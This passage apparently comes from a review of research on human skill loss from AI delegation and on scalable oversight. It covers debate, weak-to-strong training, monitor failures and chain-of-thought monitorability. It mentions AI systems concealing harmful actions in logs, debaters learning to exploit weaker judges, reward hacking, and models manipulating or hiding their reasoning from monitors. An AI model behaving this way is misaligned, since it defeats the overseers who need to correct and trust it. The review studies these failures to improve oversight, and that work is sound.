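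With the baseline values α = 0.05 and β = 0.03, a person with H = 0.80 gains about 0.005 of capability per time step if they delegate a tenth of their work, and loses about 0.008 if they delegate half. They break even when they delegate roughly a quarter.

Equation 2 describes how reliance spreads. Delegation rises at a speed set by γ when the AI's capability, K, exceeds the person's. The last term represents social pressure, where D̄ is the average delegation in the population and δ is how strongly people follow it. This term is never negative, so delegation can spread even among people who are still more capable than the AI.

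Together the equations describe a loop in which people delegate, lose skill, find the AI better by comparison and delegate more. A higher K speeds up this loop. The name "enrichment paradox" comes from ecology, where Michael Rosenzweig showed in 1971 that a richer food supply can destabilise populations of predators and prey.

### Where the threshold of 0.85 comes from

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 time steps, with random noise and a 5% chance at each step that the AI was unavailable. They ran the simulation 50 times for each of 50 values of K.

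| AI capability (K) | Average human capability at the end (H) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

The threshold is the value of K at which H falls most steeply. Varying the other settings moved it between about 0.82 and 0.92.

The value 0.85 does not follow from the equations alone. Under the equations, a population with full skill and no delegation stays that way as long as K is below 1. Total dependence (H = 0, D = 1) is also stable, at any value of K. The population's starting point determines which state it ends up in. Park and colleagues attribute the collapse below K = 1 to noise, which pushes people over the dividing line between the two outcomes.

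However, the simulated people all start near H = 0.80 and D = 0.10. With the baseline values (and γ = δ = 0.5), the dividing line for K = 0.85 passes through roughly H = 0.94 and D = 0.09. The simulated people begin with less skill and more delegation than that, so under the equations they would become dependent even without noise. A population that started closer to full skill could tolerate a higher K. The figure of 0.85 therefore depends on an assumption about how skilled and reliant people already are.

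The rival model in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) also has two stable outcomes, one with high skill and little delegation and the other with low skill and heavy delegation. As the AI improves, the boundary between them shifts gradually, so more starting points lead to low skill. Under the model's default settings, when a person and the AI both have a skill of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the person ends up dependent if they start by delegating more than a third of their tasks. When both have a skill of 0.8, the limit is 11%. The critical level of AI skill depends on a person's ability and reliance, so no single level would serve as a warning for everyone.

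### Comparing real models with the threshold

Even if 0.85 were the right threshold for everyone, GPT-4's ratio depends too much on which tests are included and how its performance is estimated to show whether it was above or below that threshold. Without the coding benchmark, its average rises from 0.86 to 0.93. Park and colleagues note that a less favourable estimate of its bar exam performance, between the 60th and 69th percentile, would lower the average to 0.83. A percentile is a rank among candidates, so converting it into a ratio of scores requires a further assumption. Park and colleagues think the uncertainty about GPT-4 doesn't matter because later models are well above 0.85 either way.

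Averaging scores across domains is also questionable. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, warn that scores on different benchmarks are not comparable. An average of 0.86 could describe a system that is nearly expert in all four domains, or one that matches experts in three and does very poorly on part of the fourth. People who oversee the second system's work in that fourth domain would have little reason to delegate to it.

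Because the ratio is capped at 1, it cannot measure superhuman skill. On GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) gives scores of about 65% for human experts, 39% for GPT-4 in late 2023 and 94% for the leading model in 2026. Without the cap, the ratio rose from 0.60 to 1.45. With the cap, it is 1 for the 2026 model, as it would be for a system that only just matched the experts. Removing the cap would be of limited help, because a perfect score gives a ratio of 1.54 on GPQA and only 1.11 on MMLU.

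The ratio also depends on how much time the test allows. Margondai and colleagues cite results published in 2025 for RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the humans scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. The uncapped ratio was therefore about 4 at two hours and 0.5 at 32 hours.

In the model, K alone is not enough to tell a dangerous technology from a harmless one. Calculators are practically perfect at arithmetic, and Park and colleagues attribute their safety to their narrow *scope*, the share of mental work they can take over. Their rough estimates of scope are 1% for calculators and 70% for current AI. The simulations use scope, but neither equation includes it.

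### Students, endoscopists and pilots

Park and colleagues estimate the forgetting rate β in different fields from one observed loss of skill, ℓ, over a period t, using β = −ln(1 − ℓ)/t. For students, a 17% loss over four sessions gives −ln(0.83)/4 ≈ 0.047 per session. Some value of β will fit any single loss exactly, so an exact fit is not evidence for the model, as they acknowledge, and the underlying studies are more informative than the fits.

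The student figure comes from a field experiment in high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues (2025). According to *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration*, students with unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor performed better during practice but scored 17% lower than the control group when they later worked alone. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. This is good evidence that the way people use AI affects what they learn. But the control group was also still learning the material, so some of the 17% may be skill that the AI users never acquired, though all of it is treated as forgetting in the model. The distinction matters for oversight because protecting the skills of experienced reviewers would not help trainees who never become competent.

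The evidence on experienced professionals comes mostly from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist examines the bowel for growths that could become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish clinics that introduced AI to highlight possible growths. In examinations done without AI, endoscopists found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before the introduction and 22.4% afterward, a relative drop of 21%. The study covered 19 endoscopists and 1,443 examinations without AI, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The review's search found no other direct study of lost skill.

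Margondai and colleagues report several published objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the study did not report how long endoscopists spent looking. The number of growths found per examination and the detection of advanced growths also did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured the share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 mm.

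| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. For experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding a growth were 0.93 times the original odds. The 95% confidence interval was 0.76 to 1.12, so a modest loss is possible. The Polish decline corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, just outside the interval, though the two studies counted different things. The experienced group did no better with the AI, so they may not have relied on it much. Some inexperienced endoscopists did very few examinations in the last phase; one did only 14.

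The two results may be compatible. The Polish clinics were still using AI for other patients when the unassisted examinations took place, whereas the Norwegian endoscopists had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss might fade once endoscopists stop using AI. AI may even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that using AI in initial training improved the quality of later examinations, but the study was retrospective and included only six endoscopists.

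Park and colleagues say that 38% of airline pilots failed basic tests of awareness after long use of autopilots, but the study they cite, *Thoughts in Flight* (Casner and Schooler, 2014), reports no such failure rate. Casner and Schooler asked 18 pilots what they were thinking about as they flew a simulator.

Figures of 38% and 44% do appear in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), which reports a related experiment. Sixteen Boeing 747 pilots had to navigate without the flight computer. Six (38%) failed to fly the published heading after abandoning a landing, and seven (44%) misjudged the point at which to abandon it. Their ability to control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact. But nobody had given these pilots the same tests earlier in their careers, so the experiment did not measure a decline. The model treats 38% as the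 average skill lost over 240 months, which assumes that all the pilots could once have passed.

The model's estimate for navigation is also weak. It derives a 30% loss of skill from a correlation of −0.68 between use of satellite navigation and spatial memory, but a correlation does not measure the size of a loss.

### The fit to school tests

The most ambitious test of the model uses mathematics scores from PISA, the OECD's international assessment of 15-year-olds, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With three parameters, the model accounts for 94.6% of the variation in 102 scores. Park and colleagues compare it with two simpler descriptions using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters. Lower values are better. Their model has a BIC of 521, compared with 541 for separate straight lines for each country and 547 for exponential decay.

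The comparison is less favourable to Park and colleagues' model than it looks, because the model's three parameters leave out the starting skill level for each country. Equation 1 describes how skill changes, so it needs these levels too. The exponential model's 16 parameters already include a level for each country. Counting the 15 starting levels would add about 69 to the BIC of Park and colleagues' model and rank it below both rival models.

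The data also contain no measure of delegation to AI (D). Park and colleagues use internet adoption as a proxy, and the series ends in 2022, before chatbots such as ChatGPT were in wide use. They accept that school scores have many other influences, including the pandemic and changes to the curriculum, and that the fit cannot establish a cause. The fit uses only equation 1, and AI capability (K) appears only in equation 2, so even a perfect fit would leave the threshold untested. Park and colleagues describe the threshold as "a model-derived hypothesis rather than an established empirical fact", which seems right.

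### Can people regain lost skills?

Park and colleagues describe the loss as practically irreversible. They say a society that delegated to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without it to recover. They estimate that recovery takes about 1/(αε) time steps, or 2,000 for α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01.

That estimate uses the learning rate at H = 0 throughout, but in equation 1 learning speeds up as skill returns. With no delegation (D = 0), the time to get from H = 0 to H = 0.5 is

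t = ln(102) / (1.01α) ≈ 4.6/α.

For α = 0.05, this is about 92 time steps. Elsewhere in the paper, Park and colleagues give a recovery time of 77.8 for the same ε. With the baseline values, recovery is actually faster than the loss. Full delegation takes about 146 steps to reduce H from 0.80 to 0.01, and practice without AI restores it to 0.80 in about 105.

Converting the model's steps into years is guesswork. The learning rate α is 0.05 in the simulations, 0.013 in the school-test fit, and set to 1 by convention in the calibrations for students, endoscopists and pilots. Recovery to H = 0.5 would therefore take about 92, 350 or 5 units of time respectively, and the units differ across these cases.

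The model still has a trap, but it comes from reliance on the AI. While the AI remains available, people with hardly any skill have good reason to keep delegating, so they never get the practice that would restore their skill. An organisation could escape the trap by requiring practice, provided somebody can still teach the skill.

Park and colleagues simulate such a rule at K = 0.90. They find that capability settles at 0.305 instead of 0.159 when people must do 20% of tasks without AI, and describe this as preserving 92% more capability. But 0.305 is less than two-fifths of the 0.80 that people started with, and 40% mandatory practice raises capability only to 0.53. Unreliable AI has a similar effect because people must do the work themselves whenever it fails. Capability is 0.127 with perfectly reliable AI and 0.346 with AI that fails a quarter of the time.

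In Huang and Vishnoi's model, the trap disappears if people delegate a constant share of their work, because skill then settles at the same level wherever it started. With the default settings, that level is 0.67 if people delegate 20% of tasks and 0.11 if they delegate 80%. Neither model has the data needed to determine how much practice is enough, but both suggest that an occasional day without AI would preserve only a little skill.

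### Evidence against a general loss of skill

Using a tool to reduce mental work is known as *cognitive offloading*, and research on older tools is fairly reassuring. Margondai and colleagues cite meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. Another meta-analysis, of 57 studies covering more than 400,000 older adults, linked the use of everyday technology to a lower risk of cognitive impairment. The calculator studies seem more relevant to overseers, because the research on older adults concerns general mental decline. People with better cognitive health may also be more likely to use technology in the first place.

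The evidence specific to generative AI is newer and weaker. In one study of 54 essay writers, 83% of those using a chatbot could not accurately quote what they had just written, but other researchers have since published criticisms of the study's analysis. Several surveys link heavier use of AI with less critical thinking. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that surveys taken at one moment do not establish that anyone's skill has declined. People who already think less critically may rely on AI more.

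Margondai and colleagues consider it an open question whether generative AI will turn out differently from calculators. A difference is plausible because a calculator leaves the user to decide what to calculate, while a chatbot can also take over the composition and reasoning. The student experiment fits this explanation, since the harm came from the tutor that students could use without restriction.

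People could also use the time AI saves them to work on other skills. Park and colleagues tested this in a two-skill version of their model. When people moved all the time saved on one skill to the other, their combined capability rose slightly above its original level, but the benefit lasted only while the AI was poor at the second skill. For example, an engineer might stop writing code to concentrate on reviewing it, but AI systems are increasingly doing the reviewing too.

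### What skill loss would mean for oversight

The World Economic Forum article applies Bainbridge's irony of automation to AI. Its "oversight paradox" is that better AI could weaken oversight, because it leaves overseers with less practice at the work they have to judge. In one example, a lawyer spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and gradually gets worse at noticing what a draft has left out. The article claims that many overseers today could no longer do the work unaided, but offers no measurements to support this.

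The argument is strongest if reviewing provides no practice. Equation 1 assumes that a delegated task contributes nothing to learning, however closely someone checks it. The pilot experiment gives some reason to doubt this. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, which led Casner and colleagues to suggest that actively following the automation might help preserve skill. This is only a correlation among 16 people, and the less attentive pilots may already have been worse navigators. If Casner and colleagues are right, careful review would help maintain an overseer's ability, but inattentive approval would not.

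Doing a task and checking it may also require different skills. Casner and colleagues secretly gave the pilots faulty instruments and switched off the usual warnings. When the altimeter was faulty, all 16 said something was wrong, but only 69% checked the other altimeters, and 75% followed the faulty reading until they had strayed from their assigned altitude. Noticing a problem was apparently easier than working out what to do about it. A single number for human capability cannot show which of these abilities an overseer has lost.

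Relative ability matters for oversight even if people lose no skill. Margondai and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people and AI working together with the better of the two alone. Working together improved results by about 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better at the task and worsened them by about 0.54 when the AI was better. Most of the experiments used simple systems that predate current models. The pattern supports the expectation that synergy, the most demanding standard for effective oversight, is lost once the AI is the stronger partner. That happens at a ratio of 1 for the particular people and task, which is also where the capability ratio is capped.

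The capability ratio measures how well a system performs when it is trying to score well on a test, and the model built on it concerns whether people keep their skills. A high ratio therefore gives no information about whether an overseer could detect concealment. A system with a ratio of 0.6 might hide a harmful action in a log that nobody reads, while one with a ratio of 1 might leave everything open to inspection. Unlike the ratio S/A in Li and colleagues' race model, the capability ratio has no term for oversight, and it also leaves out whether the overseer has enough time or a working stop button.

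Organisations can measure the relevant skills more directly. Margondai and colleagues propose planting known errors in an AI system's output and recording how many the reviewers catch. Park and colleagues suggest watching skill measurements for greater variability and slower recovery after a setback, which often precede abrupt changes in other complex systems. This works only if skill loss has a tipping point. Planting errors would be useful either way, and repeating the exercise without the AI's help would show whether reviewers could still do the work themselves.

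## Experiments in which weaker judges assess stronger systems

Experiments on scalable oversight, like tests with planted errors, rely on researchers already knowing the right answers. A judge who lacks some of the knowledge or ability needed to answer a set of questions tries to answer them with help from a stronger AI system. The researchers then compare the judge's accuracy with the judge's accuracy alone and, in the better designs, with the stronger system's accuracy alone.

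Beating the first baseline shows only that the help was useful. A judge who goes from 50% to 70% with the help of a system that scores 80% would have scored higher by copying the system's answers. The judge may have corrected some of the system's errors, but must have introduced a larger number of new ones.

### Sandwiching

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed testing oversight on tasks where a model is already more capable than most people but less capable than experts. This approach is called *sandwiching* because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts assess the result only at the end. If a method kept passing this test, people might reasonably use it on tasks that no human expert could assess.

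In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues tried a simplified version. They used questions from MMLU, the academic test also used in the capability ratio, and from QuALITY, a reading test based on stories of about 5,000 words. An answer key replaced the experts. Participants could chat freely with a language model, but a five-minute limit kept them from reading a whole story.

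| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone (best prompting method) | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model beat both baselines on both tests. They found ways to test its answers, such as asking about each option in a fresh conversation or asking for a quotation from the story. Part of the gain probably came from the fact that people can check a quotation in seconds, even when they couldn't have found the right passage themselves in five minutes.

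These results warrant caution for several reasons. Bowman and colleagues excluded one of the five participants in each test because that person outscored the model unaided. They also revealed the correct answer after every question, which nobody could do for a real overseer. On MMLU, participants were also overconfident. When their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

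### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

People also steer AI systems by rating their outputs during training. If the raters cannot tell good work from bad, the system may learn their mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem with a small model in place of the human raters. They trained the small model (the supervisor) on correct answers and had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. They then trained a much stronger model (the student) on those labels. To find the strong model's ceiling, they also trained a copy of it on correct answers. Their measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

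PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5. A student that copied all its supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, would have a PGR of 0.

The students nearly always beat their supervisors, by a margin that depended on the task. On 22 language tests, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. In chess puzzles, students could recover more than 40% when the supervisor was only somewhat weaker, but close to none with the weakest supervisors. When predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. This is the most worrying result, because developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

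Burns and colleagues improved on these figures in some cases. Rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, raised the median recovery on the language tests from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest supervisor and strongest student. Passing the labels up through two models of intermediate size helped in chess, but did little for the language tests and nothing for predicting preferences. In the theoretical model of nested oversight, intermediate steps also help only under some conditions.

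When the gap between supervisor and student was large, long training made the student worse, because it started to learn the supervisor's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical analysis, likewise attributes the main limits to the weak supervisor and the training objective.

These students may have had an easier task than future systems will. Their pretraining text already contained many human-level answers, whereas there may be no comparable record of superhuman ones. Future models will probably also be better at imitating human errors than these students were at imitating a small model's errors. Even a high PGR means only that the system gives more right answers, not that the overseer is any better at telling which ones are wrong.

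### Debate and consultancy

Debate is meant to improve the judge's own decision. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, on the theory that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate with questions about stories from the QuALITY dataset. The debaters could read the story but the judge could not. They argued for three rounds, quoting from the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. In the comparison condition, *consultancy*, the judge questioned a single AI that argued for one answer, and that answer was wrong half the time.

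| | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, without the story | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Human judges of debates were nearly as accurate as people in an earlier study who had the story in front of them and scored 89%. When the judges were at least 75% confident, they were right 94% of the time. When Khan and colleagues selected for more persuasive arguments, AI judges became more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. This fits the theory, since a debater has an opponent who can expose a misleading argument and a consultant does not.

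However, these judges lacked only information, and could have understood the story if someone had shown it to them. Khan and colleagues also point out that without verified quotations, a debater on the wrong side could have made up a different story.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate and consultancy on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science, with AI models as judges. In some tasks, the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was less capable. Debate beat consultancy overall, but on these tasks it had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. On the text-only ones, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference, and Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better without it. When there was a source article, every judge did best by reading it directly.

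In the same experiments, when the consultant in consultancy argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, judges were as easily convinced when that answer was wrong as when it was right. A developer who used these verdicts for training would be rewarding the system's mistakes. In debate, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected somewhat more of the right ones.

### Experiments with newer models

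*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps. In its version of debate, one copy of a strong model solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defends its solution. A second copy, the critic, says whether the solution is right, and a weaker judge decides. The baseline is the same procedure without the critic. The paper scores judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything.

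| Task | Strong model (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 points |
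| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 points |

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the two pairs that did not benefit. The gap in problem-solving ability does not explain who benefited, because it is almost the same in the first two rows (8.5 and 8.7 points), but only the first judge gained from the critic. Further rounds of argument after the opening statements added no measurable benefit.

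Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The pairs that benefited were also the most capable, so general ability may still play a part.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used human judges, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater. Across five experiments, 507 participants chose between two claims about a little-known technology. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about the technology. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy changed it little (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

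An accuracy of 57.6% is modest when there are only two options. People who start at 41.3% would reach 50% by guessing, so part of the gain may have come from weakening false beliefs without leading people to the right answer. Accuracy also rose from 50.6% to 58.4% on related questions that the debate had not covered. Carro and colleagues say the benefit transferred to these questions, but the difference was far from statistically significant. Group judgement looks more promising. When several people judged the same debate and cast votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

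AI judges gave mixed results in the same study. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, whereas Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was just short of statistically significant. Both models could already answer most of the questions on their own, so debate had less room to improve their accuracy.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, published in July 2026, tests a method in which two AI consultants that disagree cooperate, rather than compete, to find the exact source of their disagreement. Either consultant may change its answer during the discussion. A weak judge then reads the discussion and answers the question. The test used 620 expert-level questions on which exactly one consultant was right at first.

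| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after two independent consultations | 57.0% |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Stronger consultant alone | 64.6% |

The new method clearly beats debate, but debate is a weak baseline here. Picking one of the consultants' two answers at random would score 50%. Always following the stronger consultant would score slightly higher than the new method, although a real judge may not know which consultant is stronger.

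The judge also contributed very little. GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted the consultants' agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The method seems useful for getting better answers from two honest consultants, but hardly for letting a weak judge oversee them. The paper assumes the consultants are honest, and warns that they may agree on a wrong answer.

### When people and AI systems decide together

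A much larger body of research studies people working with an AI system whose only role is to help them. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

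As noted earlier, a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI working together helps when the person is the stronger partner and hurts when the AI is. They illustrate this with experiments that used the same interface for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

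Their explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to rely on their own judgement, while those who are bad at it overrule the AI in the wrong places. The type of task mattered too. Human-AI combinations lost 0.27 standard deviations on tasks with a fixed set of options and gained 0.19 on creative tasks, though the gain was not statistically significant. Approving or rejecting an AI system's output is a choice between fixed options, so the 0.27 loss is probably the better guide to oversight.

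Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, and found much the same pattern. People did 0.53 standard deviations better with AI than without it. In the minority of comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The researchers' checks of the agents' work were small, so the exact figures could change.

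People might do better if they could learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants got feedback showing the correct answers. When the AI explained its advice but participants got no feedback, the human–AI combination scored 0.31 standard deviations below the better of the human or the AI alone. With both explanations and feedback, it scored 0.30 above, although the credible interval, from −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could be responsible.

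Even if feedback helps, somebody has to know the right answer to give it. If the system is superhuman at the task, there may be nobody who knows the answer when the overseer needs feedback. Overseers could practise on problems with known answers, but it's unclear how much of what they learned would carry over to problems whose answers nobody knows.

Average accuracy is also an incomplete measure of oversight. A person who wrongly overrules an AI ten times and stops one disastrous action lowers average accuracy but may still be worth having. The meta-analyses weight all errors within a task equally, so they cannot show whether a weaker overseer with a veto does more good than harm.

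### Failures without a capability gap

If a capability gap were the main cause of failed oversight, more capable monitors should miss less. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) tested nine language models as monitors that had to decide whether an assistant's reply had leaked another customer's data. (Xu uses "oversight gap" to mean how far a monitor falls short of the best score its evidence allows, not the difference between oversight needed and oversight achieved.) Some leaks looked exactly like legitimate data, so no monitor could have caught them from a single record. Others were so obvious that a 20-line program caught every one, but the monitors did only slightly better than chance on them.

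Xu found no sign that the more capable models did better on the obvious leaks. Telling the monitors what to check closed 61% of the shortfall. The monitors needed a second run of the same request, and an explicit rule for comparing the two, to catch leaks that were not visible in a single record. A similar problem seems to have affected the judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiments who summarised criticism without checking it.

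These results are good evidence that some oversight fails because of poor procedure, and that people can fix part of the problem with little effort. They are weaker evidence about capability in general, because a study of nine models could have detected only a large effect, and the check was easy once a monitor knew to make it. Someone also has to know what to tell the monitor. The capability gap could matter again if an agent's work is beyond its overseer's understanding, because there may be nobody who can write that instruction.

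### Known answers, short tasks and obedient liars

In all of these experiments, the researchers used an answer key to tell whether a method worked. Burns and colleagues found that stopping training at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language tests, but finding that moment also required the correct answers. Elasky and colleagues suggest checking before deployment whether a critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. Developers can do that for code, but it would be much harder for a research plan whose merits will take years to become clear.

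The tasks were also short. Khan and colleagues limited debates to 900 words, and Carro and colleagues allowed each debater three turns of at most 100 words. In the original debate proposal, debaters would handle longer problems by narrowing their dispute to one small point, and the judge would need to settle only that point. Khan and colleagues had judges assess whole transcripts, so their success does not show that this narrowing works on large tasks.

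Few of the stronger systems had any reason of their own to mislead. Some debaters and consultants argued for false answers because they were instructed to, like the Houdinis in the simulated oversight games, but their developers had generally trained them to be honest. A system trained to win might behave differently. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 experiments that trained models through debate. In one, accuracy in mathematical reasoning improved, but the debaters also learned to exploit the weaker judge. In the other, debate training led to less *reward hacking* than a standard method that uses AI feedback. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's work.

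The judges also had the advantage of knowing which question was in dispute, whereas someone who monitors an agent through hours of ordinary work must first notice that there is anything to dispute.

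## Tests of how well frontier models can be monitored

An overseer can notice a problem in an agent's work only if the problem leaves a trace. *Monitorability* is the degree to which a monitor can detect undesired behaviour from such traces. Researchers have begun to measure it in *frontier models*, the most capable current models. Several of the newest are harder to monitor than models released months earlier. How much this matters depends on which traces the monitor reads and what kind of misbehaviour it is meant to detect.

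### What a monitor can read

In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, lists four sources of evidence a monitor can read: an agent's actions, its chain of thought, the messages it exchanges with other AI systems, and its *activations*. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally to produce each word. The monitor is usually another AI model, as AISI notes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

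An agent cannot do much without acting, but its actions can look innocent. If it deletes a file, it may be tidying up or destroying evidence. The chain of thought can reveal which, sometimes before the agent acts, but the model writes this text itself and may leave things out. Activations do not depend on what the model writes, but people can only partly interpret them.

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025) found that monitors that can read the chain of thought outperform those that see only actions. In one test from *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, monitored records of agents' work for sabotage. At a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, it caught 99% of cases when it could read both reasoning and actions, and 54% when it could read only actions.

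Models need to write out their reasoning to solve harder problems because they can do only a limited amount of computation in a single step (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). A model writes down an intermediate result, reads it back in and continues from there, so part of its computation passes through text that a monitor can read.

A model's written reasoning is informative only if training has not taught the model to make it misleading. *An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), describes how the company has tried to ensure this. If developers reward a model for its results and never grade its reasoning, training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything there. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it kept the raw chain of thought from users, mainly to avoid pressure to make it presentable.

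A readable chain of thought depends on the model needing to write out its reasoning and on training that doesn't shape the text. Developers could unintentionally remove either condition. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and research groups, called readable reasoning a useful but possibly fragile opportunity for AI safety, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

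### How training can erode it

Pachocki now says that OpenAI's ability to rely on the chain of thought is "progressively diminishing", and gives three causes. First, agents increasingly mix reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, which brings training pressure closer to the reasoning. Second, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Third, better *pretraining* (the initial training on large amounts of text) lets them do more without written reasoning.

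Developers can also put training pressure on a model's reasoning by accident. OpenAI disclosed that it had mistakenly graded the chains of thought of several models during training, including GPT-5.4 Instant. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it expects that enough of this pressure would reduce it. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside reviewer at the AI safety group Redwood Research thought the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. That estimate seems fair for a null result from a few models.

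A design change could make models harder to monitor than a training mistake would. If a model could do much more computation before it had to write anything, it would need to write out less of its reasoning. The Information reported in September 2026 that Astra used a new technique that may have had this effect. According to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026), OpenAI disputes the report and says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was unintended.

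Outsiders currently have no good way to settle such disputes. Redwood Research proposes that independent evaluators verify each company's figures for *opaque serial depth*, roughly the amount of step-by-step computation a model can do without passing through readable text. The figures would cover internal prototypes as well as released models. Interviews with employees and a whistleblower channel could be enough to verify them, so evaluators would not need to see the designs.

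### What 25 experts expected

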